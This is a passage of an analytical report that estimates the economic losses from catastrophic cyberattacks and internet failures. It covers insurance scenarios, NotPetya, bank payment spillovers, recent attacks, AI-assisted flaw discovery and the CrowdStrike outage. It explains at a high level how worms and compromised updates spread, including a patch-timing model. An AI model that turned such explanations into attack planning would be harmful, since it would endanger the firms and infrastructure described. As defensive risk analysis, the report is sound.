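GDP@Risk = sum over five years of (baseline GDP − GDP in the scenario)

| | 3 weeks | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers without power | 8.9 million | 11.3 million | 13.1 million |
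| Direct losses | £7.2 billion | £18.1 billion | £53.6 billion |
| Supply-chain losses | £4.4 billion | £10.9 billion | £31.8 billion |
| Trade shock | −1.1% | −6.0% | −15.8% |
| Confidence shock | −2% | −4% | −6% |
| GDP@Risk | £49 billion | £129 billion | £442 billion |

GDP@Risk is four to five times the direct and supply-chain losses combined, so most of the estimated damage happens after the power is back. In the 12-week variant, the economy takes about four years to recover. Firms move away, investors go elsewhere and consumers spend less.

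Some of the shocks are easy to check. The Oxford model uses quarterly periods, and Kelly and colleagues assume that labour productivity halves wherever the power is off. In the six-week variant, 17.6% of the population lose power for 21 of the quarter's 91 days, so national productivity falls by 17.6% × 50% × 21/91, or 2.0%, which matches the shock they used. They based the trade shock on the cargo that passes through the affected ports. The confidence shocks of 2%, 4% and 6% look more like judgements, although lost confidence is one of the main reasons the damage lasts.

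The direct losses are also questionable. The calculation divides a sector's value added by its electricity use, then multiplies the result by the electricity the sector loses. This assumes that output falls in proportion to power, which is reasonable for a steelworks but less so for construction, where bricklayers can work through a power cut. Construction still has one of the highest values per kilowatt-hour, at £47, because building sites use so little electricity. Real estate has the highest, at £137, and accounts for £820 million of the direct losses in the mildest variant. Much of that sector's value added is rent, which tenants still owe during a power cut.

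### The Lloyd's payments scenario

Lloyd's, the London insurance market, worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies on a scenario about a cyberattack against a major payment system. In *Illuminating cyber crime* (Lloyd's, 2023), the attackers hide malicious code in a routine update to software that financial firms use to confirm payments. The update reaches tens of thousands of networks at once. For days or weeks, customers cannot pay for goods, and banks cannot clear payments or lend to each other. The attackers also divert money to their own accounts, and it takes months to find and repair all the damage.

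The scenario has three versions of increasing severity. In the "major" version, important systems stop working. In the "severe" version, self-copying malware encrypts many machines and the attackers steal a lot of data. In the "extreme" version, they also corrupt transaction records and backups, so nobody can trust the data that remain.

The Lloyd's report *Counting the economic cost* projects the worst of the shock in the first year and a full recovery by the third. Losses are highest in countries that depend heavily on finance and online shopping. On average across the severity levels, the United States loses $1.1 trillion over five years, China $470 billion and Japan $200 billion.

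The global loss ranges from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion, with a weighted average of $3.5 trillion and an expected loss of $140 billion. If p is the probability of each severity and L is its loss, then:

- Expected loss = sum of (p × L)
- Weighted average = expected loss ÷ sum of p

The announcement omits the loss for the middle severity, but the other figures imply that it is about $9 trillion.

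| Severity | Stated probability | Five-year loss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 3.32% | $2.2 trillion | $73 billion |
| Severe | 0.50% | about $9 trillion | $45 billion |
| Extreme | 0.12% | $16 trillion | $19 billion |
| Total | 3.94% | | $137 billion |

The expected loss is $137 billion, or about $140 billion. Dividing $137 billion by 3.94%, the chance that one of the three attacks happens, gives the weighted average of $3.5 trillion. This is the average loss if one of the attacks happens, while the expected loss also accounts for the much greater chance that none does. More than half of the expected loss comes from the mildest attack.

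The stated probabilities contain an inconsistency. Lloyd's describes 3.32% as the chance of a major attack in the next five years, but also calls it a 1-in-30-year event. An event with a 1-in-30 chance each year has a much higher chance over five years:

1 − (1 − 1/30)⁵ = 15.6%

If 3.32% were the five-year probability, the return period would be about 150 years. The Lloyd's methodology page is also unclear, since it defines probability over five years but gives "average annual loss" as another name for the expected loss. Lloyd's probably mislabelled annual probabilities as five-year ones, since 1/30 is 3.33% and 1/200 is 0.50%. If so, the expected loss from attacks over the next five years is about $700 billion, not $140 billion. The $3.5 trillion average would barely change, because it depends on how likely each severity is relative to the others.

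A more basic problem is that none of the three attacks has ever happened. Lloyd's used real attacks as precedents, but the most expensive one it gives a figure for, the 2017 NotPetya malware, caused about $10 billion of damage. Even the mildest scenario has a loss 220 times as large. Lloyd's also acknowledges that most payment firms run their own software, with "potentially few common dependencies", and that strict standards separate different payment mechanisms, so one flaw would be unlikely to stop card payments and lending between banks at the same time. This makes the 1-in-30 chance look high, although a supplier that many of these firms unknowingly rely on could still be a weak point.

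### The Sybil Logic Bomb

*Sybil Logic Bomb Cyber Catastrophe Scenario* (Ruffle, Bowman and colleagues, 2014) examines an attack that corrupts data without stopping any service. Sybil is an imaginary company with about half of the world market for business databases and 300,000 business customers. An insider adds a logic bomb, harmful code that stays dormant until triggered, to a routine update. For 15 months it introduces small errors into customers' data and backups. A bank misprices its loans and a water company spills sewage, but nobody connects the incidents.

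Sybil eventually finds and removes the code, but this does not repair the data. Most companies have no clean backup recent enough to be useful, and they can't tell which of their later problems come from the attack. Ruffle and colleagues call the resulting loss of trust in computers an "information malaise".

To estimate the cost, the researchers took 600 large companies, which together represent about a quarter of world GDP. For each industry, they combined the share of companies likely to use Sybil with a score from 1 to 10 for how much the business depends on it. Mining scored 1 because a mine can keep digging with a faulty database, while pharmaceuticals scored 9 because drug companies use databases in clinical trials. The researchers multiplied the combined score by each company's revenue, added a similar estimate for governments, and used the results to set the size of the shock to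 each country. They then entered shocks to productivity, share prices and consumption into the Oxford model.

| Variant | Size of shocks | Time before discovery | GDP@Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | 15 months | $4.5 trillion |
| S2 | 1.5 | 15 months | $7.4 trillion |
| S3 | 1.75 | 15 months | $8.8 trillion |
| X1 | 1.75 | 24 months | $15 trillion |

The last two variants differ only in how long the code goes unnoticed, and the extra nine months raises the loss by 70%. Increasing every shock by three quarters, from S1 to S3, nearly doubles the loss. Using the same measure, Ruffle and colleagues estimate the loss from the 2007–2008 financial crisis at $20 trillion.

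The Sybil report gives a scenario of this severity a 1% chance per year, but calls this a very approximate figure based on expert judgement. The same probability cannot apply to both a loss of $4.5 trillion and one of $15 trillion. The later Lloyd's scenario gives a 1-in-1,000 chance to a loss of $16 trillion and a 1-in-30 chance to one of $2.2 trillion, so 1% seems to fit the mildest Sybil variant best. The agreement between the two scenarios is weak evidence because the same research centre worked on both.

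Ruffle and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of their method. Each stage adds to the uncertainty of the one before, and they say they are pushing economic models "outside their comfort zone". If three successive stages could each be wrong by a factor of two, the final figure could be wrong by a factor of eight. The model's price forecast illustrates the problem. In the most extreme variant, the recession lasts 12 months and American consumer prices end up 33% below the baseline. In the Great Depression, which lasted years, they fell by about 25%.

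### Pandemics, solar storms and AI

The Lloyd's programme eventually covered seven hazards, so cyberattacks can be compared with other disasters. Lloyd's (2024) estimated average losses of $13.6 trillion from a pandemic and $5.2 trillion from a long economic stagnation. Lloyd's (2025), the last of the series, estimated an average loss of $2.4 trillion from a solar storm. Dividing a scenario's expected loss by its average loss gives the total probability assumed for that scenario.

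| Scenario | Average loss | Range | Expected loss | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | $13.6 trillion | $7.3–41.7 trillion | $396 billion | 2.9% |
| Economic stagnation | $5.2 trillion | $4.6–16.9 trillion | $62 billion | 1.2% |
| Attack on payments | $3.5 trillion | $2.2–16 trillion | $140 billion | 4.0% |
| Solar storm | $2.4 trillion | $1.2–9.1 trillion | $17 billion | 0.7% |

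The average pandemic costs almost four times as much as the average attack on payments, but its expected loss is less than three times as large because Lloyd's considers the attack more likely. The pandemic estimate is better supported, since the modellers could use data from COVID-19.

For other scenarios, Lloyd’s (2024) estimated that a geopolitical conflict would cost $14.5 trillion on average and up to $50 trillion, and that a volcanic eruption would cost $1.6 trillion. Extreme weather that damaged food and water supplies would cost $5 trillion, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

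Even the worst attack on payments would cost little compared with world output over five years. Lloyd's puts the pandemic's $41.7 trillion loss at 6.4% of global GDP over that period, which implies total output of about $650 trillion. The attack's $16 trillion loss would be about 2.5% of that. This would be a very serious recession, but these calculations don't show how it would lead to the deaths of 10% of humanity.

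None of the seven scenarios concerns artificial intelligence. The closest recent equivalent is in *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape* (2026), from Swiss Re Institute, the research arm of a large reinsurer. Gallin (2026) reports its estimate of what would happen if share prices on the S&P 500, which AI companies heavily influence, stayed 20% lower relative to earnings. American households would lose at least $10 trillion of wealth, and demand in the United States would fall by 1 to 2 percentage points or more. With American GDP at roughly $30 trillion, that is at least $300–600 billion a year. These losses would come from investors changing their minds about AI, so the estimate doesn't measure the cost of an AI system that malfunctions or that someone uses as a weapon.

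### Why the estimates differ so much

Published estimates of losses from hypothetical cyberattacks range from billions of dollars to trillions. According to Out-Law News, an earlier Lloyd's study estimated that an attack on a cloud provider would cause an average loss of $53 billion, with a range of $15 billion to $121 billion. Professional Security reports a Cambridge scenario in which malware encrypts nearly 30 million devices within 24 hours, at a cost of $85 billion to $193 billion. According to CIR Magazine, the security company Dragos estimated losses of $329.5 billion for a severe year of attacks on industrial equipment, with an annual probability of 0.4%. The "severe" attack on payments has a similar stated probability, 0.5%, but would cost about 27 times as much.

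Some of the gap is expected because the events differ, but much of it probably comes from which losses the researchers count. In the British electricity study, adding five years of lost confidence, investment and trade to the immediate losses more than quadrupled the total. A finance ministry has to consider these added losses, though a company estimating its likely insurance claims can ignore most of them.

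Duration also has a large effect. From the mildest to the most severe electricity variant, the number of customers affected multiplied by the days without power rises about sixfold, but GDP@Risk rises ninefold. Kelly and colleagues explain that a long outage causes types of damage that a short one does not, such as firms relocating.

Assumptions about whether firms can replace lost supplies can matter as much. KPMG's *The economic impact of a systemic cyber incident to the rail network* (2025), written for the UK government, estimates that a week without the railway's communications system would cost £1.8 billion. Trains would run slowly or not at all, and KPMG modelled the disruption on Storm Eunice in 2022. About £1.3 billion of the total comes mainly from missing freight and its effects along supply chains. For that figure, KPMG assumed that the construction, cement and glass industries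 would cut production in proportion to the supplies they lost. It acknowledges that firms could replace some of these supplies, and if they replaced half, the total would fall to roughly £1.2 billion.

How governments respond affects both how long the outage lasts and how quickly the economy recovers. The variants in the electricity study reflect how quickly the authorities can get enough trained people into the substations. In the Oxford model, central banks change interest rates according to a fixed rule, although in a real crisis they might do far more or be unable to cut rates further.

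Estimates of lost output can depend heavily on assumptions about recovery. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies calculated GDP@Risk for several possible recoveries. The results, as reported by Cambridge Judge Business School, ranged from $3.3 trillion with a rapid recovery to $82.4 trillion with a depression, a 25-fold difference even though the disaster had already begun.

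### Stress tests and forecasts

The scenarios from Ruffle and colleagues, Kelly and colleagues and KPMG are stress tests, which show whether an organisation could cope with a particular event. All three sources say that their scenarios are not predictions. An insurer can use the Sybil scenario to check whether it has enough capital to pay for product recalls and lawsuits against company directors while its own investments are losing value. A bank might discover that it cannot pay its staff without one software supplier, which would be worth knowing even if the $3.5 trillion estimate were wrong by a factor of three.

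A stress test can estimate the loss from an invented scenario without assigning it a probability, but calculating an expected loss requires one. Readers go wrong when they treat the scenario's loss as a forecast, or multiply it by a rough guess at the probability and treat the result as a measurement. The name GDP@Risk adds to the confusion because Cambridge researchers have used it in two ways. In the Sybil and electricity studies, it is the loss if the event happens. Elsewhere, the University of Cambridge used it for an expected loss of $4.56 trillion over ten years in the world's major cities, which accounts for the probabilities of many threats. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Cambridge Global Risk Index* similarly gives an expected loss of $577 billion for 2019. That figure is not comparable with the $4.5 trillion Sybil loss because it includes the chance that nothing happens.

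Adding losses from different scenarios can also mislead. The UK government's *Independent research on the economic impact of cyber attacks on the UK*, a collection that includes the KPMG rail study, warns against summing its estimates into a single effect on GDP, because the studies use different methods. The Lloyd's scenarios share a method, but a war could include a cyberattack on banks, so adding their losses could count the same lost output twice.

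## Malware

Scenario studies estimate the cost of hypothetical attacks. Economists have also measured some of the damage that malware has done.

Most malicious software harms one organisation at a time. Attackers can reach many at once in three main ways:

- **Worms** spread by themselves, usually through a flaw that the machines share.
- **Compromised updates** come from a trusted supplier. Attackers hide their code in an ordinary software update, and customers install it themselves.
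- **Attacks on shared suppliers** need only one break-in. If a supplier runs a service or holds data for thousands of customers, all of them can suffer even though their own computers are clean.

Canvas, a learning platform that many American universities use, is a recent example of a shared supplier. *Attacks on US firms have moved from stealing data to stopping production* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a hacking group breached Canvas in May 2026, affecting close to 9,000 institutions.

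The best defence against malware depends on how it spreads. A company that installs updates promptly is safer from worms, but it will also be among the first to install an update that attackers have tampered with.

### A simple model of an outbreak

A worm's outbreak can grow only if R, the number of new infections per infection, is above 1. For a worm that exploits a single flaw, R is roughly:

R = c × d × u

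- **c** is the number of other computers that an infected computer reaches before someone disconnects it.
- **d** is the share of computers that run the flawed program.
- **u** is the share of those computers whose owners have not yet installed the repair, or patch.

Suppose c is 4 and nobody has installed the patch, so u is 1. If computers connect at random, the worm eventually infects a share z of vulnerable computers, where z = 1 − e^(−Rz). The size of the outbreak then depends on how many computers run the same program.

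| Computers running the flawed program | R | Vulnerable computers infected | All computers infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 98% | 98% |
| 50% | 2 | 80% | 40% |
| 30% | 1.2 | 31% | 9% |
| 25% or fewer | 1 or less | almost none | almost none |

Software diversity limits a worm's spread in two ways. When only 30% of computers run the program it exploits, fewer computers can be infected, and each infected computer passes the worm to fewer others.

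Now suppose that every computer runs the program, and that once a patch is available, owners install it on half of the remaining computers every H days. If attackers release a worm T days after the patch, the unpatched share is u = 2^(−T/H). With c at 4, the outbreak can grow only if u is above one quarter, so T must be less than 2H. If owners halve the unpatched share every 15 days, a worm released 30 days after the patch cannot cause a growing outbreak. A worm released after 6 days would infect about 71% of all computers. To prevent that outbreak from growing, owners would have to halve the unpatched share every 3 days.

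Attackers sometimes exploit a zero-day, a flaw for which no patch exists yet. Then u is 1, and only diversity and quick disconnection can limit the outbreak.

Real computers connect in clusters rather than at random. Those inside one company can often reach each other easily but have few links to other companies, so a worm may take over a whole company without spreading to others. Companies can lower c by dividing their networks into separate parts, a practice called segmentation.

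### NotPetya

NotPetya is the best-studied case of malware spreading through the world economy. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) describes how Russian military intelligence released it on 27 June 2017 to cripple Ukrainian banks, firms and government bodies. The attackers got in through accounting software that companies in Ukraine used for tax returns. The malware then spread by itself and reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but the attackers had no system for tracking the codes that would unlock them.

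Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw that NotPetya exploited in 2017, but many firms reportedly put off updates because they feared the changes would interfere with their other software. NotPetya could also enter patched computers by using passwords it collected from an unpatched one, so a company's safety could depend on the least protected computer in its network. The simple model leaves out this kind of spread because it treats a patched computer as immune.

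Crosignani and colleagues had supply-chain data for eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that NotPetya hit directly. Together these companies reported about $1.8 billion in costs. The drug company Merck lost $670 million and could not fill orders for some products, including vaccines. FedEx lost $400 million, and its European subsidiary was still doing some work by hand six weeks later. The advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because its systems were not fully integrated.

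The shipping company Maersk lost about $300 million and spent ten days reinstalling 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Yet its volume fell by only 20%, because staff handled the rest manually. A case study from Columbia University's school of public policy (SIPA, 2022) identifies network segmentation and a robust data recovery plan as protections against such an attack.

The usual estimate of the total damage, repeated by the network security company Aviatrix, is more than $10 billion, but it is much less well documented than the $1.8 billion. Most of the difference would have to come from victims that Crosignani and colleagues left out, such as Ukrainian organisations, private firms and hospitals, and from companies that lost business without being infected.

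### Losses among customers

Crosignani and colleagues studied how much the attack harmed companies that traded with the eight victims. They combined a database of almost a million supply relationships with the accounts of 15,781 firms from 2014 to 2018, and found 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the victims.

They compared each customer with firms of similar size in the same industry and country that did not buy from a victim. In simplified form, they estimated:

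profit ÷ assets = the firm's usual level + the average for its peers that year + β × A

A is 1 for customers of the victims in 2017 and 2018, and 0 otherwise, so β measures how much worse those customers did than their peers after the attack. A stricter version uses only peers that also had a supplier in the victim's industry. For example, it would compare a maker of medical equipment that shipped with Maersk to one that used another shipping line.

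This is a good design because NotPetya infected the victims through their offices in Ukraine, and having offices there had little to do with how well their customers were run. Profits at the two groups of firms had also followed similar trends before the attack.

| Group | Change in profit as a share of assets |
|---|---|
| All customers of the victims | −1.3 percentage points |
| Customers with one to four suppliers in the victim's industry | −2.9 points |
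| Customers with five or more such suppliers | no significant change |
| Suppliers of the victims | no significant change |
| Customers of the affected customers | no significant change |

A fall of 1.3 percentage points is about a quarter of the median firm's profit. The estimate is fairly imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 2.5 points, but several versions of the comparison gave similar results.

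Customers of the firms hit by NotPetya escaped damage if they had several alternative suppliers, which is strong evidence that the ease of replacing a supplier determines how far a shock spreads. The damage also did not spread beyond direct customers. In Inoue and Todo's simulations of an earthquake, losses spread throughout Japan, but NotPetya disabled far fewer firms than the simulated earthquake, and only for a few weeks.

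Customers coped by spending cash reserves and borrowing more, mostly by drawing on credit that banks had already agreed to provide. They paid slightly more interest but did not cut jobs or investment. Within six months they had formed 13–15% more new relationships with alternative suppliers than similar firms, and they were later more likely to leave the supplier that had failed them. Crosignani and colleagues point out that the economy was growing and credit was easy to get, so the same attack during a financial crisis might have done more harm.

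Their best-known result is that customers lost $7.3 billion in profits, four times the direct losses. *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023), the journal version, keeps the fourfold figure. This estimate is much less reliable than the finding that customers lost money. Using the averages in the 2020 paper, the total comes to $7.3 billion if each customer lost 1.3% of its profits, but the comparison with peers found a loss equal to 1.3% of *assets*. Applying that larger loss to every customer gives about $118 billion, which is hard to believe for an attack with an estimated total cost of around $10 billion. The peer comparison gives small and giant firms equal weight, so it is probably a poor guide to losses at the giants, which own most of the assets.

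Some lost sales may also have gone to competitors in the comparison group, which would widen the gap between the groups by more than it reduced total output. The study is good evidence that losses pass to customers, but "four times" is not a reliable general multiplier for cyberattacks.

### An attack that stops a large bank's payments

No attack has yet stopped payments at a major American bank for long enough to study the consequences, so economists have simulated one. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022), in *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system*, studied the network through which banks send each other large payments. They used a method they call a "pre-mortem", in which they assume that an attack has succeeded and work out how the damage would spread.

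In the main scenario of *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020, revised 2021), an attack stops one of the five most active banks from sending payments, but other banks keep paying into it. Money piles up there, and the other banks run short of the reserves they need for their own payments. On average, the spillovers impair 31% of the network, and on some days the result is significantly worse. The 31% estimate replaces the 38% in the 2020 version.

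The damage grows if the other banks notice that something is wrong and hold on to their money. The missed payments can then exceed 2.5 times the country's daily GDP. They are not equivalent to lost output, because banks can make delayed payments the next day and many large payments only move money between financial firms. The harm to production would depend on how long the stoppage lasted and whether companies could still pay staff and suppliers.

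Eisenbach and colleagues also found that attacks on groups of small banks could impair a significant part of the network. Small banks might fail together if they relied on the same technology supplier. This makes the common-mode failure in the Lloyd's payments scenario more plausible, though on a much smaller scale.

The study assumes that the attack succeeds, so it does not estimate how likely that is. The Federal Reserve could also limit the damage by lending to banks that ran short of cash. Money and Banking's *Cyber risk financial stability and the payments system* points out that research of this kind often needs data on individual transactions that are not public, so outsiders would find the 31% hard to check.

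Large payment systems sometimes fail without an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) cites a technical fault at the Bank of England in 2023 and an outage of the euro area's payment system in February 2025. Both disrupted financial business, but neither caused a banking crisis.

### Costly attacks in 2025 and 2026

A cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover halted its production for five weeks from 1 September 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent organisation that classifies cyberattacks, estimated the cost at £1.9 billion, the highest for any cyberattack in British history. MCAC's *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025) reports that the Centre counted 5,000 affected businesses and did not expect a full recovery until January 2026.

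The effect also appears in national statistics. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, estimated that motor vehicle manufacturing fell by 28.6% in September 2025, which took 0.17 percentage points off that month's GDP growth. Total GDP fell by 0.1%, so without the drop in vehicle production it would have been roughly flat or slightly up. Restructuring at another plant, which had reduced the output of commercial vehicles, also contributed to the drop.

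British GDP is about £250 billion a month, so 0.17% is a little over £400 million. The Cyber Monitoring Centre's estimate of £1.9 billion is more than four times as large, but the ONS figure covers only one month and one industry. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*, the Centre's estimate includes the victim's lost business, the cost of rebuilding computer systems and the losses of suppliers. That total is about 0.06% of Britain's annual output, although the attack was a serious blow to small suppliers that depended on one customer.

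In October 2026, attacks hit food retailers, which supply a basic need. *Grocery Giant Ahold Delhaize Estimates Financial Toll of October Cyberattack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Ahold Delhaize, a large supermarket group, expected one of these attacks to reduce its fourth-quarter sales by €200–250 million. That is roughly 1% of the group's quarterly sales.

In France, attackers shut down supermarket refrigerators. According to AFP's *French supermarket chains say cyberattack forced refrigerator shutdown* (2026), two chains reported 250 to 300 affected shops, and prosecutors indicated that the attack had caused fires. *French Supermarket Cyberattack Exposes Potential Risks for U.S. Grocers* (Bosch, 2026) puts the total at about 700 supermarkets. The losses would be small in a national economy, but the case matters because the attack physically affected hundreds of sites at once.

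### Faster discovery of software flaws

Artificial intelligence makes it easier to find flaws in software and to write code that exploits them. In the simple model, this can shorten T, the time owners have to install a patch.

In 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published two analyses of how cyberattacks could affect finance. In May, *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* warned that losses from an extreme cyberattack could leave institutions short of funding, raise doubts about their solvency and disrupt wider markets. The June analysis, by Adrian and colleagues, explained how an attack could affect many institutions at once.

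The main danger is arguably the scale of attacks rather than new kinds of attack. Banks rely on the same cloud platforms, operating systems and open-source programs. If AI helps attackers find a flaw in one of these, they can use it against many banks before most have installed a patch. Failures at different banks would then be correlated. Many banks also depend on the same few suppliers of AI and cloud services, and neither the banks nor the authorities have a complete picture of these dependencies.

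Adrian and colleagues cite figures from the security company CrowdStrike to show how little time defenders have. In 2025, attackers who had broken into a network took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first computer, 65% less than a year earlier. AI may explain only part of this speedup. Most of the intrusions used no malware, because the attackers moved through accounts and systems that the victims trusted. Faster patching does little to stop attackers who log in with stolen passwords.

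Poorer countries may face more risk, since their banks use the same global software but often have fewer people to install patches. The IMF convincingly explains how failures could become correlated, but it doesn't show how much more likely a system-wide failure has become.

### The evidence on Claude Mythos

The alarm in 2026 was largely about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April but withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. In Anthropic's tests, it found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could secure their software.

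The research group Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills, and the evidence for the two is quite different.

**Exploiting flaws.** On Epoch AI's index of about fifteen tests, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, also found that Mythos Preview improved on earlier models, especially in simulated multi-stage attacks.

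**Finding flaws.** At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious software flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 level. The rise may partly reflect spending rather than a leap in AI capability, since Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the Mythos Preview model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on the search. In curl, a heavily checked code library that developers had already scanned with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

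Epoch AI concludes that the abilities are real, and that if they became widely available, companies would have to patch much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. This supports the IMF's concern about speed, but gives less support to the idea that one model suddenly made a vast number of hidden flaws discoverable.

AI could also weaken the protection that comes from diversity. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) describes a prototype worm, presented by researchers in June 2026, that uses AI to adapt as it spreads. An ordinary worm can't infect computers that lack the flaw it exploits. A worm that could look for a different flaw on each computer would have many more possible victims, which means a higher d in the model. *You can't patch your way out of it* (Page, 2026) reports that some experts saw no reason to panic. A laboratory prototype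 also doesn't show how well such a worm would do against organisations trying to stop it. Still, Anthropic warned in October that AI-powered worms could soon spread across smart devices, according to *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (eNCA, 2026).

### Defenders with the same tools

Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, and they have some advantages. A software company can search its own code before releasing it, and a single patch can protect every customer who installs it. According to Epoch AI, the security company Palo Alto Networks, a partner in Project Glasswing, reported that frontier models did the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. The curl result is also encouraging because it suggests that a new model may find little in code that defenders have already searched thoroughly.

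Adrian and colleagues list five defensive uses of AI:

- spotting unusual behaviour that may reveal an intruder
- detecting stolen accounts and payment fraud
- isolating infected systems and deciding what to restore first
- finding flaws before attackers do
- reporting risks to managers and regulators

They doubt that these uses will fully offset the danger. AI defences need good data and careful integration with a company's other systems, which many firms lack, and the AI systems can have flaws too. Finding a flaw also doesn't protect users until they install a fix. If a model helps a supplier write a patch in a day but a hospital takes six months to install it, the hospital remains exposed in the meantime, and attackers may learn about the flaw from the patch.

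AI will probably help defenders most where software companies can update their products automatically. The outlook is worse for old industrial equipment, small firms and devices whose makers have gone out of business. Adrian and colleagues therefore put much emphasis on limiting the damage after a break-in, through segmentation, strict access control and tested recovery plans.

### The gap between costly attacks and global catastrophe

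No malware attack has come near a global catastrophe. NotPetya caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, about 0.01% of world output in 2017. Even a larger version of the same attack would fall far short of a catastrophe that killed 10% of the world's people.

The malware would have to do lasting damage to physical equipment. Maersk recovered in ten days because its computers still worked once staff had reinstalled the software. If malware destroyed large electrical transformers in many countries, power companies would need replacements that can take a year or more to build. The French attack shows that malware can have physical effects, but supermarket refrigerators are much easier to replace than transformers.

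Restoration could also fail even if no machinery were damaged. Attackers might corrupt backups for months before anyone noticed, as in the Sybil scenario, or disable the communications that repair crews need. Engineers would then have to rebuild systems from scratch while other organisations competed for the same specialists.

The attack would also have to remove the alternatives. NotPetya's victims had competitors that were still working, and their customers could borrow from banks that were still open. Malware that stopped most shipping companies and banks at once would remove both options. Even then, people could do some of the work by hand, as Maersk's staff did, so the attack would also have to disable services such as electricity and water for longer than stocks lasted.

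Disabling many power stations and waterworks with malware would be difficult because they use different kinds of control equipment, and malware that damages one may do nothing to another. AI could reduce this difficulty by helping attackers adapt their code to each site. Some potential attackers also have reasons to avoid widespread damage, since criminals want victims who can pay and most governments depend on the same world economy as their enemies. But an attacker who wanted only a limited attack could still start a much larger one, because malware can spread far beyond its intended target, as NotPetya did.

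## Internet failure

Internet services can also fail on a large scale without an attack. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes more of the year's major outages to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling faults than to cyberattacks.

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks that pass data to each other. These networks rely on several other systems, so the internet can fail in at least eight different ways. The table gives rough ranges for the reach and repair time of each.

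| What fails | Usual reach | Usual repair time |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | local or regional | hours to days, or over a year if large transformers burn out |
| Cables | local or regional | days on land, weeks at sea |
| Satellites | regional, or global if a whole system fails | hours for a software fault, months or years for a replacement |
| Routing | one operator's users, sometimes worldwide | minutes to hours |
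| Naming system | one company or service | hours |
| Time signals | global if satellites send the wrong time | hours |
| Cloud platforms | one region, with effects on users elsewhere | hours to about a day |
| Widely installed software | global | days or weeks |

### From power supplies to time signals

Data centres have batteries and generators, but the switch to backup power can go wrong. In October 2026, a fault in an underground cable cut the main power supply to one of Google's three London data centre zones. Haranas reports that a badly configured controller contributed to the failure, which disrupted services for about six hours. The affected users included banks, courts and hospitals.

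Submarine cables carry nearly all the data that travels between continents. Anchors and fishing gear cause most of the 150 to 200 faults a year, and users rarely notice because operators reroute the data through other cables. Tonga had only one international cable when a volcanic eruption broke it in January 2022. The main island relied on limited satellite links for about five weeks, until a ship repaired the cable. The economic cost of the outage is hard to separate from the damage from the eruption and tsunami.

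Countries with several cables can also lose their connections if the cables follow the same route. In March 2024, four cables failed off Côte d'Ivoire at about the same time, probably because of movement on the seabed. More than ten African countries had slow or interrupted service, and repairs took weeks.

In routing, networks exchange information about which addresses they can reach. In February 2026, a clean-up program at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, misread an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' addresses, a quarter of those in one of Cloudflare's services, and connections to them failed. The disruption lasted six hours, according to Haranas.

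The Domain Name System translates names, such as a company's web address, into the numerical addresses that computers use. Operators keep more than a thousand copies of its top level around the world, so the whole system is unlikely to fail, though a single company can still lose its own entry.

Phone networks, power grids and stock exchanges also need accurate time, which many of them get from navigation satellites. In January 2016 an error in GPS shifted its time signal by 13 microseconds, causing faults in some telecommunications equipment for about 12 hours. Operators with accurate local clocks can operate without the satellites for a while.

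### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update for its security software to computers running Windows. *The 21st Field* (Tokar, 2026) traces the fault to a mismatch between two parts of the program, one built for 20 inputs and the other for 21. The mismatch caused no trouble for five months, until the update made the program try to read the missing input.

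CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million devices had crashed. Many could not download the correction, so technicians had to restart them by hand. Fewer than 1% of Windows machines failed, but many of those that did ran important services. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled thousands of flights.

Estimates of the outage's cost vary widely. Anderson Economic Group, an American research firm, gave an early estimate of $1 billion (Techeconomy). Rosanes (2026), in *Gallagher Re creates digital risk unit as AI reshapes accumulation*, puts the loss to Fortune 500 companies at up to $5.4 billion. The monitoring company Parametrix estimated losses of $1.94 billion in health care and $1.15 billion in banking (AccuWeather, *We finally know what caused the global tech outage*). Its head put the worldwide loss at about $15 billion (TweakTown, *Global Windows outage estimated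 to cost Earth multiple billions*).

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

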